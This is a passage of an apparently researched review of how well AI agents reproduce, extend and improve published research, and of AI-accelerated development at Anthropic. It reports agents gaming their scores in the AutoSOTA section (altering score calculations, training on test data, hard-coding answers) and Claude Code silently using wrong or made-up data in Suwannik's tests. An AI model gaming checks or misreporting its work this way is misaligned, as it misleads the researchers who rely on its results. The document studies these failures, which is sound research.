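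Some of the gap between partial and full scores comes from the number of criteria, which is 38 for the median task. If they carried equal weight, an agent would have to meet at least 35 to score above 90%. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would do this on about 46% of tasks. With an 80% chance it would do so on about 4%, and with a 59% chance on almost none. GPT-6-Astra did so far more often, so the criteria it meets must be concentrated in some papers, while it falls far short on others. The ten agents' successes were also concentrated, with all 80 full reproductions coming from 22 of the 93 tasks.

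GPT-5.6-sol graded the requirements that needed scientific judgement, but it was also one of the ten contestants, so its own score deserves some suspicion. The researchers included only tasks that an expert had already completed in the same software, so an agent's failure can't mean that the paper's result was impossible to obtain.

*PRBench* (2026), a smaller test, found much the same in physics. Its best agent scored 34% overall on 30 tasks from published papers. The agents were moderately good at understanding the methods and following instructions, but they consistently failed to get the numbers right, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish.

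### Training an agent to reproduce papers

All of these tests use models as their developers released them. In August 2026, a company called Inherent reported an attempt to train AI specifically to replicate research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) first built a set of tasks called Replica. A language model went through 100 well-known papers, published between 1990 and 2026, and blanked out figures that showed results. Each of the 310 missing figures became a task, in which the agent has one hour and a seventh of a GPU to run the experiment and redraw the figure. Many of the original experiments were far too large for those limits, so the agent often has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim.

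The agent, Faraday, is a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, the fairly small model that also took part in RECLAIM. It can hand its programming to Codex, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5, so its main job is to decide what to try and judge the results. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks, all from machine learning. Faraday made eight attempts at a task, and a grader scored each one on how well the figure matched, whether it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment was the right one, how well the agent used its computing time and whether it cheated. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

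The other 68 tasks came from papers that use AI in the sciences, which Faraday had not been trained on. It beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of these, and its average was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same small model directing the same coding tool had been the worst of the agents tested. The researchers also had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, based on GPT-5.5's mistakes, but this made little difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were strong models but no longer the newest. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in July, and the researchers used Claude Opus 5 to analyse some of their results.

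Faraday's better attempts suggest what it learned. One task came from a paper on agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own code over many generations. The experiment tests whether improvements found this way also help other models. Faraday ran such a search and transferred the best agent it found. The rival agent skipped the search and wrote an "improved" agent by hand, so its figure was not evidence of whether the search works.

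The size of the gain is less certain. Faraday was trained with the same kind of grader that scored the final comparison, so it may partly have learned to produce work that this grader scores highly. The grader's ranking of attempts agreed only weakly with human experts' ranking of the same attempts, at 0.19 on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. The experts did not agree much with each other either (0.30), and the researchers had picked these tasks because two versions of the grader disagreed about them. In another check, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. But these were cases where the grader had already scored Faraday far ahead, and Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show how Faraday compares on the average task.

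Even a smaller gain would matter for self-improvement. Faraday's training is evidence that practice can improve what a model can do with a paper, so the scores on the other benchmarks may not reflect a fixed limit. Producing the practice material takes little human work, since software makes the tasks and people only inspect them. Because the gain is in the weights, the agent keeps it for every paper it reads afterwards. However, people designed and ran this training, and Faraday had no part in setting it up.

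### Papers the model already knows

Starace and colleagues thought the models they tested in 2025 were unlikely to have learned the papers' code in training, because the papers were so recent, but they warned that later models might, which could inflate their scores. The original code for nearly all the PaperBench papers is online, so GPT-5.5 may well have trained on some of it. Every model tested in RECLAIM came out after the papers did. Memorized code is less of a concern for papers without public code, and agents did worst on those. This is consistent with memory helping, but rebuilding a method without code is harder anyway.

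Another hint comes from Replica, where every agent did worse on newer papers. The small model that became Faraday had the steepest decline before its training. Falck and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Models have less text about recent papers to learn from, and recent experiments tend to be larger, so they are harder to shrink to an hour's work. It isn't possible to tell from their data which matters more. A cleaner test would use research questions whose answers nobody has published.

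Memory can only raise these scores, so it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that agents fail at most full reproductions. But their successes may have come from memory rather than from reading the paper they were given.

### Papers that are wrong

RECLAIM has no human attempts for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the 76 faithful attempts that missed their target did so because of a flawed paper or an unlucky training run. People often fail to reproduce papers too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite the researcher Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). A perfect agent might therefore score well below 100% on a benchmark if no one had checked that its papers could be reproduced.

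In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face held a 19-day public event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from that year's ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants fully reproduced 266 papers, about 12%. For 23% of the papers, at least one claim came out as false or contested. But different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so many of the apparent errors must have been in the attempts. People also chose what to work on and guided the agents, so the 12% does not measure what agents can do alone.

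Few benchmarks test whether an agent can recognise a published finding that does not hold up. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) does, using 39 social science studies that human teams had already repeated with new data. The original finding failed in 19 of them. The agent has to search online for new data, plan and run the analysis, and say whether the finding stands. GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 77% of the studies and GPT-5-mini on 49%, no better than chance. The other models tested were o3 and GPT-4o, and none of the four was a leading model by 2026.

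ReplicatorBench is also unusual in making the agent search for data. GPT-5 found all the data sources it needed in only 16% of cases. It scored 95% for running the analysis, but the later stages went well partly because the researchers supplied the data for them. An agent looking for a method to improve itself would have to do its own searching.

### From the paper's problem to a new one

In these tests the paper gives the agent an answer to aim for, which it would not have on a problem of its own. The archive with the logbooks, for example, has no published error rate for its own pages. An agent that doesn't check its work when it has the right number will probably do worse without it.

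In another way, reproduction is the stricter test. RECLAIM counts a faithful attempt as a failure if it misses the published number by more than the tolerance. An agent looking for a better way to read logbooks could accept a method that delivered two-thirds of the reported gain. Some of those 76 near misses might have been useful improvements. Systems such as AutoSOTA, which try to beat a published result rather than match it, therefore don't need to reproduce every paper exactly.

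Falck and colleagues also ran one small test that went beyond reproducing published figures. They had Claude invent 20 variations on figures from ten of their papers. Half applied the paper's claim to a different dataset, and half tested a different claim in the same setting. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20. The researchers did not check the grader against people on these tasks, and switching to a different dataset is about the smallest step that could count as transfer.

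## Experiments comparing agents with and without access to papers

Reproduction tests give every agent the paper it has to reproduce. To find out how well an agent would do without the paper, researchers can run the same agent twice, once with access to papers and once without.

### What a fair comparison needs

The agents with and without papers need the same model, harness, tasks and budget, and reading time has to count against the budget. Otherwise the agent with papers may do better only because it worked for longer. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found that all six models tested at different time limits scored higher with more time. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, and gives agents 4 to 18 hours for each.

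OWE-Bench has other features that a fair comparison could copy. Each model makes eight attempts at every task, so one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. Agents search a saved copy of the web from 1 October 2026, so the material stays the same between attempts. The score comes from test cases the agent never sees. On average, models scored 18 points lower on these than on the cases they could practise on, so a borrowed method might improve the practice score without much improving the score on the hidden cases.

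Comparisons this careful are expensive. Eight attempts with search and eight without, on all 26 tasks, come to 416 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer, cost about $105 per attempt, or about $44,000 in total. Most published comparisons are far smaller.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only what looking up papers adds, because blocking access to them doesn't remove what the model learned from them in training.

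### Speeding up llama.cpp

In April 2026, SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented cloud computers, reported an experiment that added a reading phase to the autoresearch loop. SkyPilot asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers.

At first the agent worked only from the code of llama.cpp, the program it was trying to speed up. Three of its first four changes made the program 0.6% to 0.9% faster, and the other made it 2.8% slower. All four were meant to speed up the arithmetic, but the processor was spending most of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. The agent then read papers on combining operations, and studied rival programs and the parts of llama.cpp written for graphics chips. Of more than 30 experiments, five produced changes worth keeping, and four of those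 merged separate passes over the same data into one. SkyPilot reported that text generation became 15% faster on an x86 machine (the Intel type of processor) and 5% faster on an ARM machine (the type in most phones). The whole project took about three hours and cost about $29.

SkyPilot concluded that coding agents find better optimizations when they read first. But it didn't run a control in which the agent worked from the code alone for the same three hours. The agent also decided to look at memory after reviewing its failed experiments, so its results came partly from trial and error.

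SkyPilot also found that studying the code of rival programs was more productive than searching arXiv, a public archive of research papers. One of the five changes copied a shortcut that llama.cpp already used on graphics chips but not on ordinary processors. The agent tried to rebuild a method from the Blockbuster paper that merges a whole block of a model's calculations, but the attempt failed because llama.cpp could not join tables of weights stored in its compressed format.

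The 15% speedup is doubtful. Over five runs on the x86 machine, the original program averaged 41.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The changed program averaged 47.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Four runs at 50 tokens per second and one stalled run at 7 would produce almost exactly the original program's figures, in which case it was usually faster than the changed program. The original program had also averaged 48.9 in an earlier test with flash attention, an optional feature, switched off. The baseline measurements on the ARM machine were noisy too.

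SkyPilot warns that other customers' jobs can slow these machines, and advises trusting a result only if its standard deviation is under 2% of the average. For the x86 baseline, it was 47%. The company is still confident that the changes helped, and suggests that they made the speed steadier. In a more reliable test of three of the changes on a quieter machine, the program processed its input 2.5% faster and generated text 0.9% faster.

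SkyPilot also tried the method on PostgreSQL, SQLite and other long-established programs, and any gains were too small to distinguish from noise. Hundreds of contributors had already spent decades optimizing that software. The company was reporting on a use of its own product but, to its credit, it published the figures that cast doubt on its headline.

### Tests with a control run

Paper Lantern is a company whose search tool gives coding agents access to more than two million computer science papers. It ran the autoresearch loop twice on the same small language model, once with the tool and once without it as a control, with 100 experiments in each run (Paper Lantern, 2026). The agent with the tool reduced the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 4.05%, and the agent without it reduced the loss by 3.67%. When the company trained the best version from each run for two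 hours, the version from the agent with the tool had a 3.2% lower loss.

Each agent ran only once, so luck could account for the difference. The control agent could also search the web, where it could have found many of the same papers, so the test measures the value of a better search tool more than the value of papers. The published account is also inconsistent about halving the batch size (the amount of text the model trains on at each step), which the company describes as the control agent's biggest success in one place and as a failure in another.

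A second test, Paper Lantern's *9 Benchmarks* (2026), produced much larger gains. A Claude agent wrote programs for nine office and software tasks, with and without the search tool. The improvements ranged from 2% to 80%, with the largest in extracting data from PDF files, where the share of correct fields was 32% without the tool and 57% with it. The agent without it had cut the middle out of long documents even though the model reading them could take in the whole text, a mistake an agent could correct without a paper.

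The result on legal contracts is better evidence that reading helped. The agent with the tool used two papers published a few weeks earlier, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. One suggested choosing the relevant sections of a contract before extracting clauses, and the other suggested a second check on each extracted clause. Accuracy rose from 44% to 76%.

Several of the nine improvements also used more computing power, which makes the comparison less fair. For database queries, the improved program wrote seven versions and took the most common answer. For code review, it ran three separate reviews and kept the problems that at least two of them found. These ideas came from papers, but a control agent with the same extra computing power might have closed part of the gap.

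In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent they had built to search the scientific literature before each change it makes to a program. Without the searches, the agent raised its score on predicting the properties of molecules from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 rounds. Its best program came from the first generation of changes, and later changes brought no further improvement. With the searches, the score reached 0.815. On packing circles into a square, the agent scored 2.735 without the searches and 2.981 with them. This fits the idea that reading helps where trial and error has stalled, but the comparison covers only these two tasks.

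### Proofs with no web, abstracts or the whole web

*PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ideal design. It gave an agent 51 theorems from 24 published papers, mostly about optimization, the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem. The agent had to prove each theorem without being given the published proof. It was tested under three conditions: with no web access, with a search tool that returned only titles and abstracts from before a cutoff date, and with the live web. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-sol in all three, and GPT-6-Astra graded the proofs.

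| What the agent could search | Average score | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3 | 18 of 51 |
| Abstracts from before the cutoff | 75.2 | 20 of 51 |
| The live web | 80.8 | 29 of 51 |

Access to abstracts raised the average score by about five points, but the agent completed only two more proofs, which could easily be chance. If the attempts were independent, an experimenter would need more than 2,000 theorems in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Fewer would be enough when both conditions use the same theorems, as they did here. Access to the live web added nine more proofs, but Miao and colleagues point out that the web may contain the published solutions. An agent working on an unsolved problem would not have that help.

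Testing with abstracts may also understate what reading can do, because the agent could not open the full papers and abstracts rarely explain how a proof works. But changing the harness made a bigger difference than providing abstracts. Miao and colleagues also tested five simpler harnesses for the same model, all with access to the abstracts, and these scored between 59.3 and 68.1. Their own system scored higher than all five even without web access. It plans subproblems, records which results depend on which assumptions, and rechecks them after each revision.

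### When the agent already has the right description

An agent with search may fail to find the right paper, or find it and fail to use it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by giving agents descriptions of methods known to work. The methods came from a public contest to train GPT-2, a small language model, as quickly as possible. Since June 2024, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three.

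Each of the 19 tasks starts from one record-holding program, and the agent has to match the speed of the next record-holder. If the old record is ten minutes and the new one is eight, an agent that gets down to nine has recovered 50% of the speed-up. Some agents received no hint. Others received a description of the improvement as pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), plain text or a short paper, and some received all three.

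Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table gives each model's results with hints, averaged over five ways of organising its search.

| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

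With only the short paper, every model scored below 20%, so the paper may have added nothing. Pseudocode helped o3-mini a great deal, perhaps because someone had already turned the idea into steps. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes in the hints and wrote faulty code.

Documentation for a newer tool did not help the models. One of the records relied on FlexAttention, a programming tool released in August 2024, possibly after the training data of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ended. When its documentation was added to the hints, o3-mini recovered 6% of the speed-up instead of 10%, and DeepSeek-R1 recovered 7% instead of 9%.

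Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build each new version on its own previous version, as a self-improving system would have to do. With all three hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The experiment does show that a paper's effect depends on the model reading it. An agent that can't implement a method may do better without reading its description, and an experiment that finds no benefit from papers may have used a model too weak to benefit.

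### Reading papers and notes by other agents

Agents can also write the literature. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built an archive where agents post papers for other agents to read. They asked agents to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before each project, the agents reviewed five papers by earlier agents and five from arXiv.

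The best technique from 40 agent-written papers raised GPT-4o mini's score from 70.2% to 78.2%. Three groups of agents working in parallel and sharing their papers reached about 79.8%. Schmidgall and Moor found that agents working in isolation improved the score less. However, the eight-point gain is measured from GPT-4o mini's starting score, so it includes whatever progress the agents would have made without reading each other's work.

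Because 40 papers targeted the same 500 questions, some techniques will have suited those questions by luck. The best technique also improved results on other tests and with other models, but by less, 3.3% on average.

Access to earlier work mostly made more recent agents faster. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues gave five agents series of related machine-learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each task. They ran every series twice, once with the agent keeping its files and conversation from earlier tasks and once with it starting each task afresh.

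All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their earlier work. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than they did without it. By the deadline, the difference had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with a clearly better average, up 7.6 points, while the other four finished within a point of their scores without the earlier work. Most of these results come from a single pair of runs.

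Qin and colleagues then tested whether the content of the notes mattered. On a series of energy forecasting tasks, they gave agents notes from earlier tasks in the series, notes from an unrelated series or no notes. Compared with unrelated notes, relevant notes improved three agents' first attempts by 2.6 to 5.9 points but made those agents slower to find good solutions over the whole period. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of notes led to similar final gains over having none, so receiving notes seems to have helped these two agents regardless of what the notes said.

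Experiments on access to papers could include a control in which the agent gets papers on an unrelated subject. If it did just as well with these as with relevant papers, the benefit could not have come from the methods in the relevant papers. It might come from making a plan before starting, which agents can do without papers.

### How much papers add

In the academic comparisons, access to papers or abstracts raised scores by 2% to 9%. Gains were much larger on Paper Lantern's software tasks, where the control agent sometimes began with a poor approach. This makes sense if papers are most useful for pointing out known solutions that the agent has missed. An agent that already uses the standard methods, as most do on well-studied problems, has less to gain.

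Gains might also be smaller in fields with few papers to read. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, compared 981 economics papers written by AI agents with a large collection of published abstracts. A language model had ranked the agents' papers, and those on heavily studied topics tended to rank higher. The 41 human papers in the same ranking showed no such pattern. Zampa cannot tell whether the agents benefited from what they read or from what their models had learned in training, and the ranking model may have placed papers higher because their topics were familiar. But if agents depend on having many papers on a topic, that is another reason to expect reading to help them match existing work more than surpass it.

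These estimates are all uncertain because the people who built each system also tested it, usually only once per condition. The robot experiments didn't compare agents with and without papers. The contract task is probably the best model for a larger study, because its papers were newer than the agent's training data. An experimenter could collect a hundred similarly new methods and give some agents the right paper, some an unrelated paper and some no paper, with the same computing budget for all.

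## AI systems used to improve AI methods

Many AI researchers release working code with their papers, so an agent can start from a published method and try to improve it. In 2026, several teams tested how well agents do this, while AI companies were using agents to help develop their next models. Agents did well when they could use a score to check whether each change had worked, and much worse on open questions without one. None of these projects included a control run without papers, so it is harder to tell what reading contributed.

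### AutoSOTA

In April 2026 a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing released AutoSOTA, a system that takes a published AI method, reproduces its main result and looks for changes that improve on it. "SOTA" stands for "state of the art", the best result so far on a given test. The team ran the system on recent papers from eight leading AI conferences (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *AutoSOTA*).

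A language model first selected papers that propose a method and test it, excluding theory, surveys and commentary. The team then dropped papers without public code, including those with only a promise to release it, which left 2,347. Running all of them would have cost too much, so the team tried 745 and kept 125, dropping papers if the system could not install their software or if one run of the experiment took more than four hours of GPU time.

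AutoSOTA divides the work among eight agents. One downloads the code, data and any trained models, and another reads the paper and chooses the result to beat. Others install the software, repair it when it breaks, and intervene when the same repairs are repeated without success. The system then runs the paper's original code unchanged to measure the starting score, which often differs from the published score because the hardware or software is different.

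Next, a separate research model writes a report on techniques that have worked on similar problems. AutoSOTA combines this report with its own study of the code to list at least ten possible changes. It tries them one at a time and saves each version so it can return to an earlier one. If the last three changes only adjusted settings, the next one has to alter the method itself. The system can then spend up to five more rounds getting that change to work before it gives up.

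In early trials, agents cheated more often than the team had expected. Cheating here includes changing how the score is calculated, training on the test data, and writing the expected answers into the program. AutoSOTA therefore has a list of forbidden changes and checks its ideas against the list before trying them.

The system beat the original result on 105 of the 125 papers, taking about five hours per paper. Li and colleagues reported an average gain of nearly 10%.

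### How large the gains were

The 105 gains that Li and colleagues list average 7.5%, with a median of 2.7%. Eleven papers with gains above 20% account for almost half of the total, while 23 have gains below 1%. A large percentage gain can also correspond to a small practical improvement. For example, AutoSOTA cut the gap between a delivery-planning program's routes and the best possible ones from 0.914% to 0.444%. This counts as a gain of 51.4%, but the routes became only about 0.5% shorter.

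The success rate depends on which papers count as attempts. AutoSOTA improved 84% of the 125 papers the team kept, but only 14% of the 745 it tried. The 14% figure is too low, because the team dropped some papers only for their cost. But 84% is too high for an agent looking for methods to use on itself, because it would also come across software it couldn't install.

Li and colleagues classed 64 of the improvements as changes to the algorithm, with an average gain of 8.82%, and the other 41 as tuning, with an average gain of 5.67%. The remaining 20 papers produced no valid improvement, which Li and colleagues attribute to rule-breaking that the supervising agent failed to prevent. The six cases they describe in detail show how much the improvements varied.

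| What the published method does | What AutoSOTA changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up text generation by language models | Fixed a bug and removed delays between the processor and the GPU | 13.4% |
| Infers moral values from word associations | Reduced the influence of very common word pairs and spread moral scores between words in six stages | 8.6% |
| Predicts how mutations affect protein binding | Fixed mismatched labels and mixed in predictions from an older physics program | 15.5% |
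| Rates the quality of images | Combined three summaries of each image | 2.7% |
| Forecasts share prices | Ran more simulations, with a standard technique for reducing noise, and reweighted the training goal | 19.0% |
| Plans delivery routes | Tried 16 times as many variations of each problem and added two classical ways to repair routes | 51.4% |

AutoSOTA found the bug by running the text-generation program, so that gain came from testing. The physics program's predictions were already in the protein researchers' files. The noise-reduction technique and the route repairs are textbook methods, which a language model would have learned in training. These are transfers of published methods to new programs, but they don't show that the system had to look anything up. A run without the research model's report would have tested whether it did.

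The route planner's running time also rose from about 3.7 to 103 seconds, and the original program might have found better routes too if it had run for 28 times as long. In the share-price case, the 19% improvement is measured against the error published in the paper. AutoSOTA's own run of the original program had a slightly smaller error, and measured against that, the improvement is 17.7%.

### Whether the gains would hold on fresh data

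AutoSOTA's rules forbid training on the test data, but the system still uses the test score to decide which changes to keep. If a score has a standard deviation of about 1% between runs, the best of ten useless changes will appear to improve it by about 1.5% on average. Many of the smaller gains could therefore be luck. Even when a score doesn't vary between runs, a change can help only on the particular test cases used.

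Some of the case studies look vulnerable to this. In the word-association case, the final version has six settings for how strongly moral scores spread from word to word. In the protein case, AutoSOTA tried different mixtures of the two sets of predictions and kept the best one, which was 60% to 40%. The results include no test on fresh data. AgentRxiv's best technique produced smaller gains on other tests, and these changes may too. The repaired text-generation program is more likely to stay faster, because the bug slowed it down regardless of the text.

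That repair also shows how such a system could begin to improve itself. AutoSOTA runs on language models, so a faster way to generate text could make its own model cheaper to run, but no one in the study applied the method to that model. AutoSOTA does keep a record of installation errors and their fixes, which it consults when working on later papers. This record is a lasting improvement to its harness, but it comes from the system's experience of running papers' code and only makes later installations easier.

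### Eleven algorithms in eleven fields

In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) tried the same thing with a much simpler setup. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool found ten of the eleven papers by searching for recent work with public code, public data and, where possible, a program that ran within 30 seconds. The other paper came from a student seminar. Suwannik gave each paper to Claude Code with a single paragraph of instructions. The agent had to choose one measure and one dataset, reproduce the paper's result and try to beat it in up to 20 rounds, stopping as soon as it succeeded.

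The papers came from eleven fields, including bioinformatics, molecular simulation and network security, so the test went well beyond AI methods. Claude Code reported improving on every paper, each within a working day. A program for a combinatorial problem ran 193 times as fast, one for dividing images into regions more than 1,000 times as fast, and one for bioinformatics about ten times as fast on typical data. Speedups this large cannot be due to luck, but they could be due to mistakes. Suwannik did not audit the new programs or run them outside Claude Code, and describes the results as preliminary.

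Other results are weaker than they sound. The network-security researchers had used private simulation software, so Claude Code wrote a simplified substitute and compared its results on 50 networks with the published results on 200. In the pattern-mining case, the paper's method did worse than an older one on the chosen dataset, so Claude Code compared its own method with the older one. For a problem in graph learning, it exceeded the limit, running 38 rounds before it outperformed the paper's method by replacing it with a different one. At times it also used the wrong data file or made-up data without warning, and Suwannik had to notice.

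The perfect record is also less impressive because the agent chose which result to improve. A paper may report a dozen measures on several datasets, and Claude Code had to improve on only one combination, by any margin. In some cases the new version did worse on other measures. This matters less for self-improvement than for a scientific paper, because a gain on the one relevant task can be enough when the goal is a faster program.

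In these experiments, the agent mostly took from the paper a problem, a starting program and a score to beat. The improvements appear to have come from the model's general knowledge. In one case, Claude Code realised that it could solve a problem with dynamic programming, a technique from the 1950s that solves small subproblems once and reuses the answers. It wrote in its notes that nobody in that field had used the technique on this problem. Suwannik did not check this claim, but it may well be true. If so, the agent applied a well-known method to a new problem without having to search for the method.

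### Two questions with no score to beat

AutoSOTA and Claude Code always had a metric to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave the agents the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. The agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online, so this is close to the cleaner test that reproduction benchmarks lack.

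Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw worked on two research questions. One was how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differs from what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPU time for experiments and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections.

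The agents had no trouble with the literature search. Their surveys impressed the reviewers, who found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also handled nearly all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although the team had to patch one bug in OpenClaw. But the final papers left out much of what the agents had read. They cited 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the researchers' own papers.

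The main problem was the agents' judgement about what to do with their ideas. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, objected that a few failed attempts could not support that conclusion.

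Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never went back to try something different. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. An agent trying to improve itself from the literature would face the same difficulty whenever a borrowed method failed at first, because it would have to decide whether to persist, modify the method or look for another.

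Kirgis and colleagues also tried using AI to improve the harness, a rare direct attempt to have one AI system repair the software that runs another. After some pilot runs, they gave the logs to Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, and asked it to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single case, and none of them addressed the main problems.

To test whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the failure, the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and again produced no new contribution.

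Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on 78% of such questions would fail on both 5% of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose their logs and reviews, and also that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The logs are more informative than the count because they show that good access to the literature, reasonable ideas and a large budget aren't enough if an agent abandons its ideas too early.

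Agents have done better on an open problem with a score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes giving Claude agents the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products.

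### Code written and progress made

AI companies have the strongest models and the most reason to use them on AI research, but much of their published evidence is about the amount of code AI writes. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

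Code can grow much faster than research, partly because programs written by AI may be longer than necessary and partly because people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would otherwise have spent that time on them.

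Besides programming, research involves choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and discussing the results. If programming took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, each project would take 56% as long, and the researcher would finish about 1.8 times as many. If programming took up 80% of the time, the researcher would finish about 3.3 times as many.

That calculation starts from how fast people program. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, starts instead from how much code they produce, which is the figure Anthropic reports. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. That condition is hard to meet, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

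In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Taken literally, this could mean AI was as valuable to the company as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research's blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely.

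Experiments that time people at work have found smaller effects. In METR's first trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In later trials, which METR (2026) described in February, returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most may have been missing from the experiment. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

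In a test closer to research itself, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Agents usually do best on tasks like this one, which have an exact score.

To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and had Claude models propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged the best model's proposal better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the result does not show that Claude's judgement is better overall. The company still considers people better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends, which agrees with Kirgis and colleagues' findings.

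Anthropic replies to this objection that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If so, the two failures on open questions matter less than they seem to. AutoSOTA gives this view some support, since it improved many published methods with bug fixes and familiar techniques. But these were slight improvements to 105 separate methods, and if they were combined in one system, some would overlap and others would conflict.

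### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

In August 2026 Anthropic still did not think AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's (2026) account of the company's risk report. Anthropic said it was less sure of this than before because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR measured progress by how fast successive models' scores rose on a combined index of benchmarks. This is better evidence than lines of code, since the scores measure the models the research produces.

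The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

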